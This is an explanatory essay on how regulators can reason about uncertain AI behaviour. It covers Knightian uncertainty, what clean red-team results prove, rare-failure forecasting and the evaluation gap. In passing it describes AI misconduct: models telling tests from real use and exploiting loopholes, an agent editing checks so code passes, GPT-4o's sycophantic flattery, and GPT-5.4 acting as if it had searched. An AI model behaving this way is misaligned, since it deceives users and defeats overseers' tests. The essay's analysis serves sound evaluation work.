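# Empirical uncertainty about how AI systems behave as a basis for regulatory decisions

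## What is empirical uncertainty about an AI system, and how does it differ from risk?

Regulators often have to decide about an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone knows how it will behave in use. Suppose a company asks a health regulator to approve a chatbot that advises patients about their medicines. The chatbot has passed a written pharmacy exam and done well with actors playing patients. Nobody has tested it with people who are ill at home, type in a second language and leave out much of what a pharmacist would ask about. The regulator has to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions without knowing how well it would advise them.

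Empirical uncertainty means not knowing facts about the world, in this case how an AI system behaves and what follows from its behaviour. It differs from disagreement about values. Two officials might know exactly how often the chatbot gives bad advice and still disagree about whether cheap advice is worth that many mistakes.

Some of the missing facts concern the chatbot's capability, meaning what it can do when someone tries to make it do something. Others concern its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. One success, such as working out a lethal dose, is enough to establish a capability, but a failure proves much less because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Propensity is a rate that depends on who is asking. The same chatbot might refuse to give the lethal dose to nearly every actor in a test but give it more often to desperate people who keep rephrasing the question.

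The regulator also needs to know how people will use the chatbot and what harm a mistake would cause. Patients may ask it about doses for a child or a pet. A wrong answer does no harm if the pharmacist catches it. Even a complete understanding of the software would not answer these questions, because the answers depend on what patients and pharmacists do.

Nobody completely understands the software either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that developers fit a model's internal structure to data rather than designing it piece by piece, so they have no blueprint for predicting what it will do. They can observe its outputs in the laboratory, but this is unlikely to give certainty about other settings, because performance in tests can differ from behaviour in real use, a difference known as the evaluation gap.

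### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People call all of this "risk" in everyday speech. Economists have used the word more strictly since *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) limited it to uncertainty that can be measured and kept "uncertainty" for the rest. Knight thought measurable uncertainty was "not in effect an uncertainty at all". In one of the book's examples, a champagne producer cannot predict which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the breakages become a fixed cost like wages. Fire insurance also gives building owners a fixed cost, by pooling many buildings.

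In this strict sense, a decision-maker faces risk when they can list the possible outcomes and know their probabilities well enough to calculate with them. Some AI systems meet this definition. For example, a hospital might use software that has read ten million printed prescriptions in one format and misread them at a steady rate of three in every 10,000. The hospital, like the champagne maker, knows how often to expect a failure, so it can work out how many checkers to hire.

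Even when the rate of harm is known, the probability depends on which event the regulator asks about. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), which concerns the European Union's main law on AI, gives the example of harm from conversations. Any one conversation is very unlikely to cause harm, but the chance that at least one will do so during the year is much higher. If each conversation causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% for a million conversations and above 99% for five million. A company and its critics can therefore quote very different probabilities for the same product and both be correct.

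Often the evidence is too thin to support a single probability but good enough to support a range. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, where someone knows that a probability lies between two limits and knows nothing more. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts a model's chance of producing inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, because a flat 40% would suggest more knowledge than the evaluator has. A range can still be informative. If ten million people each face a chance of harm between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, the regulator should expect between 250 and 500 of them to be harmed.

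The width of the range matters a great deal. On Sunstein's continuum, someone who knows that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% is practically dealing with risk. Someone who can say only that it lies between 1% and 99% is close to the far end, which is Knightian uncertainty: the decision-maker can list the outcomes but can assign no probabilities to them. The use of a general-purpose AI model to help build a biological weapon is a fair example. Analysts can name the event, and they have no run of past cases to count. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, set roulette, which is not uncertain in this sense, against the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention, for which there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". (Sunstein quotes the passage under the date 1921, but it comes from the 1937 article.)

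Ignorance goes further, in that some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this is usual with the most advanced AI, where nobody has a full list of what to look for, and they contrast it with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and mostly needs to find out how often the drug causes it.

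Ignorance is hard to illustrate, because a harm that someone can name no longer belongs in the category. One can only say where surprises are likely to come from, such as users of a newly released model who find applications that nobody at the developer had thought to test. Carpenter and colleagues accordingly sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios to move events out of the unimagined group. They would probably also object to classifying the biological weapon as Knightian uncertainty, because the outcome is barely specified until someone can say what a weapon designed with AI would look like and how it would be deployed.

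Knight recognized that the difference between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree in real cases. Estimating a probability requires a class of similar cases to count, and a later chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* ranks situations by how good that class is. Throws of a perfect die are all alike. Buildings exposed to fire are roughly alike, and insurers sort them into groups. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has hardly any comparable decisions to count and relies on judgement. A new AI model falls between the buildings and the factory decision. A regulator can count the failures of its predecessors, but the developer may have changed the features that the failure rate depended on.

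### How much evidence stands behind a number

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Two companies could each report that their chatbot gets 1% of dosage questions wrong, even if one counted 10,000 errors in a million cases and the other asked an engineer to guess.

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of the *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) proposed the term "weight" for the difference between such estimates. Probability reflects the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight reflects the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a weather report that tomorrow will be calm, which lowers a listener's probability of wind and adds to the weight behind it.

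New results affect the two estimates differently. Suppose the regulator runs 100 new questions on each chatbot and finds five errors each time. The company with a million cases now has 10,005 errors in 1,000,100, so its estimate moves from 1% to 1.0004%. If the engineer's guess deserves about as much trust as one error in 100 cases, adding the new results makes six errors in 200, and that estimate triples to 3%. A regulator who saw only "1%" on both application forms could not have known which estimate would change more.

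Keynes was not sure that weight had much practical use, because he could find no evident principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. More evidence is better, but at some point it is no longer worth the trouble to collect, a problem regulators will recognise.

### What more testing can and cannot settle

For some questions, the regulator needs only more evidence. For example, testing the chatbot on another 10,000 standard dosage questions will narrow the range of plausible error rates on such questions.

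Other questions are harder to answer. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) uses a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. More information may reduce factual uncertainty, which is about how the world is. It may not reduce possibilistic uncertainty, which is about what is possible at all, or structural uncertainty, which is about what the decision covers. For example, a regulator may be unsure whether to judge the chatbot as a reference book, a medical device, or a replacement for the visit to the pharmacist. Hansson also lists uncertainty about how other people will respond. Pharmacists may check prescriptions less carefully once they trust the chatbot, and no exam would reveal that.

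Nordström thinks we cannot expect time and new information to resolve the uncertainty around AI policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats uncertainty as a structural feature of complex systems, which regulators should plan around. Sunstein is more hopeful, and thinks that ignorance can turn into uncertainty over time, and uncertainty into risk.

The hopeful view seems right about many facts. For example, a year of ordinary use would show how often patients misread the chatbot's advice. But that evidence would come from patients who had already taken the advice, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time someone has counted the cases. So the claim that uncertainty about AI is permanent looks too strong for any one system but more plausible for the field, because new systems keep arriving before the records on the old ones are complete.

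Tests cannot determine how much error is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues that setting the acceptable failure rate, δ, is a public decision, not one for engineers to make or for companies to make for themselves. Experts had to agree on aviation's figure of one in a billion. For uses of AI such as emergency triage, there is no comparable consensus and no accident record from which to build one.

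An assessor's values also affect the measurement of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes an assessor who can estimate only a range for how likely a system is to lead a user to self-harm. With the same data, an assessor who wants to err towards safety can report the top of the range, while one who wants to spare companies needless requirements can report the bottom.

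### Why the distinction matters to law

Lawmakers have largely written AI rules in terms of risk. The EU AI Act sorts systems into risk categories. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the likelihood of harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. This duty makes sense where there is something to count. Fry draws a comparison with European meat inspection, where inspectors can look for particular bacteria, such as *Salmonella*. Fry argues that some AI technologies present harms whose probability and impact nobody can calculate, and that calling these harms "risks" obscures this.

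The legal scholar Margot Kaminski gives the fullest version of the criticism in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), arguing that risk regulation "works best on quantifiable problems". Formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the size of the loss. That formula works reasonably well for car crashes and wrong doses but badly for injuries to dignity or autonomy. Analysts may leave out harms that do not fit it. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks, saying it could not quantify them.

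Policy choices can also look like science when they are expressed as numbers. For example, US regulators chose a factor of one hundred to turn animal studies of carcinogens into limits for people. Kaminski uses fellow legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term "science charade" for technical experts settling political questions in this way, often without outsiders noticing. Among other complaints, Kaminski objects that risk regulation tends to assume that someone will fix a technology and then use it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it.

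Despite this warning, Kaminski allows that risk regulation may in many ways be a good enough fit for AI. Kaminski also uses the term broadly, to include the US systems for approving medicines and licensing nuclear reactors, which keep a product off the market until regulators consider it safe enough. The criticism therefore applies most to laws that require officials to measure a harm before restricting anything. Under such a law, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance make release more likely, whatever the lawmakers intended.

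### Can a regulator always assign a probability?

Many economists would say that the distinction between uncertainty and risk is a mistake. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. A regulator who approves the chatbot has acted as if the chance of disaster were low enough, and an observer could infer a probability from the decision. This view has some merit. Officials who refuse to state a probability still rely on one, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to criticise.

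Sunstein answers that choices reveal beliefs, but those beliefs may have no basis. One could infer subjective probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face real uncertainty.

Instead of giving a single number, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to the different values a probability might have. When evidence is thin, the resulting estimate moves easily, as when the guess of 1% jumped to 3%. This captures much of what Keynes meant by weight, but not all of it, because new evidence adds weight even when it rules out the middle values and leaves the extremes, which sometimes happens and widens the spread.

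The objection does not settle where the initial probability comes from. One official may start at 0.1% and another at 10%, and even if both reason correctly from there, neither can show the other to be wrong until data arrive. Ignorance is even harder to handle, because the calculation needs the size of the loss as well as its probability. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for a harm that nobody has thought of, but as Carpenter and colleagues point out, specifying the loss requires knowing something about what could go wrong.

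In practice the two camps may be closer than this suggests. Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation, and that officials can usually defend some range of probabilities, say 1% to 5%. If approval would be right at 1% and wrong at 5%, they still need a way to choose. One of several candidates is maximin, the rule of taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

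Policymakers also have to decide with incomplete evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this the evidence dilemma: AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

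## How much does a clean test result prove?

Much of the evidence regulators receive consists of clean results, tests in which the harmful behaviour the testers looked for never appeared. Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot asks it 520 questions about doses, and the pharmacists who check the answers find nothing dangerous. (AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, is the same size.) This result puts an upper limit on how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it does not show that the chatbot never does.

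To find the limit, let p be the chance of a dangerous answer to a question picked at random, and assume that the answers are independent of one another. The chance of n safe answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result would be surprising if p were large, and by convention statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

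(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Kaur (2026) takes it from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur applies it to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

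For 520 questions, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. At a million uses a day, the company has not ruled out about 5,700 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, since the limit is not an estimate. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were above the limit, a test of this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

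Getting the limit below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence. If one of the three million trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million and the company has to keep testing. Regulators of driverless cars face the same arithmetic with test mileage.

Real tests usually prove less than the number of questions suggests, because the answers are not independent. Test designers often write a few dozen templates and paraphrase each one many times, and a chatbot that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 questions provide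 about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur regards this as a rough correction, but a more careful model also raises the limit.

What the testers count also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counted prompts. Users receive individual responses, and readers could not work out from the card how often a response was harmful.

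What a clean result proves also depends on how many errors the people or programs checking the answers catch. If the pharmacists notice only half of the dangerous answers, 520 clean verdicts put an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of dangerous answers they would notice, and about twice that on the rate of all dangerous answers.

### How far a clean result should move belief

A regulator can use an upper limit to decide which failure rates to set aside, but they need the likelihood ratio to work out how much a test result should change their existing opinion. This ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a clean result is strong evidence of safety only if its ratio is close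 to zero.

Kaur compares an unsafe model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 with an acceptable one that fails half as often. The unsafe model gets through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

If a regulator began with even odds that the model is unsafe, the clean result lowers those odds to 0.77 to 1. The probability that the model is unsafe falls by six percentage points, from 50% to about 44%.

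Kaur compared two models this similar because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. An easier comparison doesn't help much. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts will usually pass a test of 520, so even against a model that never fails, the ratio is 0.59 and the regulator ends up at 37%.

The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, a clean result has a ratio of 0.07 and lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. At these rates, even a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence that the model is acceptable, because the unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. At the lower pair of rates, a single failure has a ratio of 1.54 and raises the probability from 50% to 61%. Kaur concludes that critics who call safety benchmarks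 worthless are wrong about common harms, and this seems right.

### The point at which larger tests stop helping

The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed to change the odds by any chosen amount. If the unsafe rate is p and the acceptable rate is p/2, a regulator who wants a likelihood ratio of τ or lower needs about −2 ln τ / p clean trials. Kaur's exact figures follow.

| Unsafe failure rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
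|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds that a model is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms with a lower unsafe rate, even the largest benchmark the budget allows will come out clean about as often for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one. Kaur thinks developers should stop building bigger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items.

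The boundary depends on the number of trials. Kaur assumes 100,000, which is reasonable where experts have to read the answers, but developers can already run more where other AI models do the reading. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, audited about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. With that many independent trials, the boundary falls to about two in a million.

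They claimed only that the audit should catch a new misbehaviour occurring at least once in about 35,000 items, a rate nearly seven times the limit that the rule of three would give. Their figure is higher because they assumed that the audit would need ten examples to recognise a pattern nobody had been looking for, and they allowed for as many as ten such patterns at once.

The failure rate below which a clean result proves too little also depends on the regulator's values. Halving the odds that a model is unsafe is a weak standard when the harm would be a catastrophe. Kaur shows that a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should require a hundredfold reduction. With 100,000 trials, that is possible only for failure rates above about nine in 100,000. No one knows which harms occur at rates below the threshold. Kaur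 does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons does, because the underlying rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to get more evidence. Suppose the company instead hires a skilled attacker to spend a week trying to get the chatbot to state a lethal dose, and that such attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attacker fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and a 50% probability that the model is unsafe falls to 10%. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence, at failure rates of 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for safe ones.

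The campaign's value comes from the gap between the two success rates. An attacker who breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones sounds just as formidable, but their failure has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67, which lowers the regulator's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 40%. If the attacker breaks 90% of both, their failure provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. Developers usually report only one attack success rate, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

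These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because someone has to decide which models are safe. A regulator could still reasonably ask for the control result, because without it a failed attack might only mean that the attacker was unskilled.

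An expert attacker who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires a different attacker who starts over without knowing what the first one learned.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Testers can also run fewer trials by concentrating them where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. If they ask about overdoses 100 times as often as patients do, they can count each failure on those questions as a hundredth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

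In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and Tiwari (2026) use a version of it to study models that should succeed 99.999% of the time. Plain sampling would take too many runs to measure one failure in 100,000 precisely, so they train a sampler to concentrate on inputs that tend to cause failures. Models with indistinguishable scores on standard benchmarks had substantially different failure rates.

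The same method can be applied to the model instead of the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample harmful answers from that version, and reweight them to estimate how often the original would give them. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would take 10,000 attempts on average to produce one harmful answer. The estimate is for a single question, however, so a regulator would still need to know how often people ask it.

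*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event without access to the model's internals. The method splits the event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if one answer in ten runs past 1,000 words, one in ten of those runs past 2,000, and one in ten of those runs past 4,000, then the probability of an answer longer than 4,000 words is one in 1,000. At each step, the testers look for new prompts close to those that have already reached it. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of such runaway answers, which waste computing power but are otherwise fairly harmless.

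Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use, because their prompts are strings of words drawn at random from a second model's vocabulary, and no population of users writes like that. The results are more useful for comparing models on equal terms.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

All of these methods require the test to produce some failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures from a test that produced none. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that drew a safe answer once may draw a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, which they call the question's elicitation probability. They then examine how the highest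 of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

Suppose the worst question in 100 gets a lethal answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 gets one one time in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. Even if its testers have never seen a lethal answer, the company should therefore expect a day's traffic to include at least one question that gets a lethal answer about one time in 60.

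The actual method gives each question a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is now its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

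They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their misuse tests, the forecast of the worst query's risk was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make a system look safer than it is.

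The method did worse in an independent test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

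Their analysis suggests that chance is a poor explanation for the eleven forecasts that were too low, because random error in fitting the line usually pushes the forecast up. A forecast can be too low if the tail of scores bends away from a straight line, or if real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of question that the small test missed. In the misuse tests of Jones and colleagues, a single model wrote the queries for each substance from one instruction, so the large set probably resembled the small one more closely than real traffic would. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

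Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining models until the forecasts are accurate, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may improve its score without becoming safer. For now, a forecast of this kind is better used to identify possible problems than to clear a model as safe. A forecast of trouble gives the developer a reason to investigate further, but a reassuring one may only reflect what the test left out.

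### Certificates

Some researchers want to turn such statistics into certificates that a regulator could accept. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and that a statistical tool then check the system against it. For a car's automatic braking system, the tool takes a photograph of a pedestrian, adds small random changes such as glare, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It fits a normal curve to these figures to estimate how often such changes would cause a mistake. It then averages the estimates over many photographs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

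For n independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality caps the chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more at exp(−2nt²). It holds for any pattern of scores, including when some trials have failed, but it gives a looser limit when all trials are clean. After 520 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 5.4%, more than nine times the limit from the rule of three.

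The number of trials required rises steeply as δ falls. *Bounding the Black Box* sets δ for the braking system at aviation's figure of one in a billion and notes that a developer can calculate the required sample in advance. At 99% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion clean trials. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion, which no developer could run. The paper acknowledges that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and may deny certificates to systems that are safe enough.

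When researchers add typing errors to a language model's input, its confidence figures often fail the test for a normal curve, and the certificate then has no formal guarantee. In one comparison, the tool's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is excellent accuracy for a δ of 5%, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a δ of one in a billion. The certificate also covers only the kinds of change that the authority specified beforehand.

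Interpreting a clean result for an AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps, requires a further assumption about what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2024 evaluation of two of Google's Gemini models. The testers split a dangerous task into four stages and started each model ten times at the beginning of every stage. Each model failed all 40 attempts. A model with an 8.8% chance of success at each stage would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time, so this record cannot rule out that success rate at 97.5% confidence.

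If that agent gets 100 attempts, each at a single stage, its chance of finishing the task depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it must pass four stages in a row, and its chance is under 0.6%. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 98%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the test record supports a risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but for only 10 attempts if they don't. A regulator reading "no successes in 40 runs" would therefore need to know whether the agent keeps its progress.

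Even then, the calculation holds only if the agent does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, no matter what happened earlier in the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the test does not check it.

### The questions have to come from real use

Every formula here, from the rule of three to the forecasts, assumes that the test cases come from the conditions of use, or that the testers know how to correct for the difference. Without that assumption, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use, however many trials were run. Kaur supports this with a hypothetical system that fails on every question of one kind and on no others. If such questions make up almost none of the test but almost all of what users ask, the test will probably come out clean and the system will fail nearly every time in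 use.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the term "operational profile" from software engineering for the list of what users ask and how often they ask it. The chance of failure is the sum of the relative frequencies of all the questions the system fails on. Because users ask different questions, the same chatbot can be reliable for a hospital pharmacist and unreliable for a parent with a sick child, and no single failure rate describes it.

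Zhao also separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to decide whether a product is acceptable. Tests meant to find faults rightly focus on hard and suspicious cases, but the number of faults they find is a poor guide to how often users will meet one. In a classic study of nine large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many failures as fixing 100 of those. Most safety benchmarks are closer to fault-finding, so a regulator can't infer a failure rate from them without further argument.

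Random sampling from current conditions cannot establish how a system will behave if those conditions change. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out behaviour that changes only after certification.

The method of Williams and colleagues comes closest to meeting the assumption. They take real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. The share of bad replies is then a forecast of the rate after release. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). A company with a new kind of product has no earlier conversations to use. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10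 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones.

The forecasts were not always close, either. The largest error for GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Although the questions came from real users, the test environment differed from the live product, and those differences seem to have caused most of the error.

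## Why might a system behave differently in use than under test?

Replaying ten times as many conversations would probably not have corrected Williams and colleagues' forecast about GPT-5.4's browser use, because a larger test reduces error from chance but not error from the evaluation gap.

To see the two errors separately, let q be the failure rate under test conditions and p the rate in use. If the company tests n independent questions and takes the result as an estimate of p, the average squared error is

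(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n.

Asking more test questions reduces sampling error, but not the difference between how a system behaves under test and in use. Suppose a medicines chatbot gives dangerous advice on 0.1% of test questions and 1% of patients' questions. With 10,000 test questions, the company would typically measure a rate of 0.1%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. With a million, the margin would be 0.003 percentage points. Both estimates would be about ten times lower than the rate for patients, but the second would look more trustworthy because it is more precise.

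Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Their performance is also "jagged": a model that answers expert science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture, so testers can't assume that a system that passes hard questions will pass easy ones. Later work adds evidence about agents that act on live websites and agents that work in teams.

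### Tests that measure a proxy

Testers often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy, something that usually goes with it. For the chatbot, an exam score stands in for good advice, and a thumbs-up stands in for having helped the patient. A proxy can mislead in either direction, but training a model to score well on it usually makes the model look better than it is. Loopholes in a test can also inflate scores. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass a set of checks might edit the checks instead. In a test of dangerous capabilities, doing this would make the agent look more dangerous than it is.

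OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. One of the changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

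OpenAI had tested the combined model on standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide and health. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time.

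The company also has experienced staff chat with each new model before release. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

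A bigger trial with users would probably not have prevented this. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model on their preferences, so a bigger trial would only have measured more precisely how much they liked the model. A test that counted sycophantic answers might have caught the problem with a few hundred questions. OpenAI said it was adding such tests and would block future launches over problems of this kind, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

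### Test questions that the model has seen before

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. A model that has memorized the answers will do better on the test than on new questions.

Suppose the chatbot scores 92% on its pharmacy exam, but half of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It then scores 84% on the other half, so its error rate on new questions is 16%, twice the 8% measured on the full exam. To detect this, the company would have to write new questions, keep them private, and compare the scores. Adding more questions from the same published collection would not reveal the difference.

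When a high score on an exam is taken as evidence of safety, memorised answers make a chatbot look safer than it is. A model also looks safer than it is if its developer has trained it to refuse the requests on a public list of harmful ones, but it still answers them when they are worded differently. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that can recite the answer to a published question about viruses may not be able to help anyone in a laboratory.

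### Users and tools that the test left out

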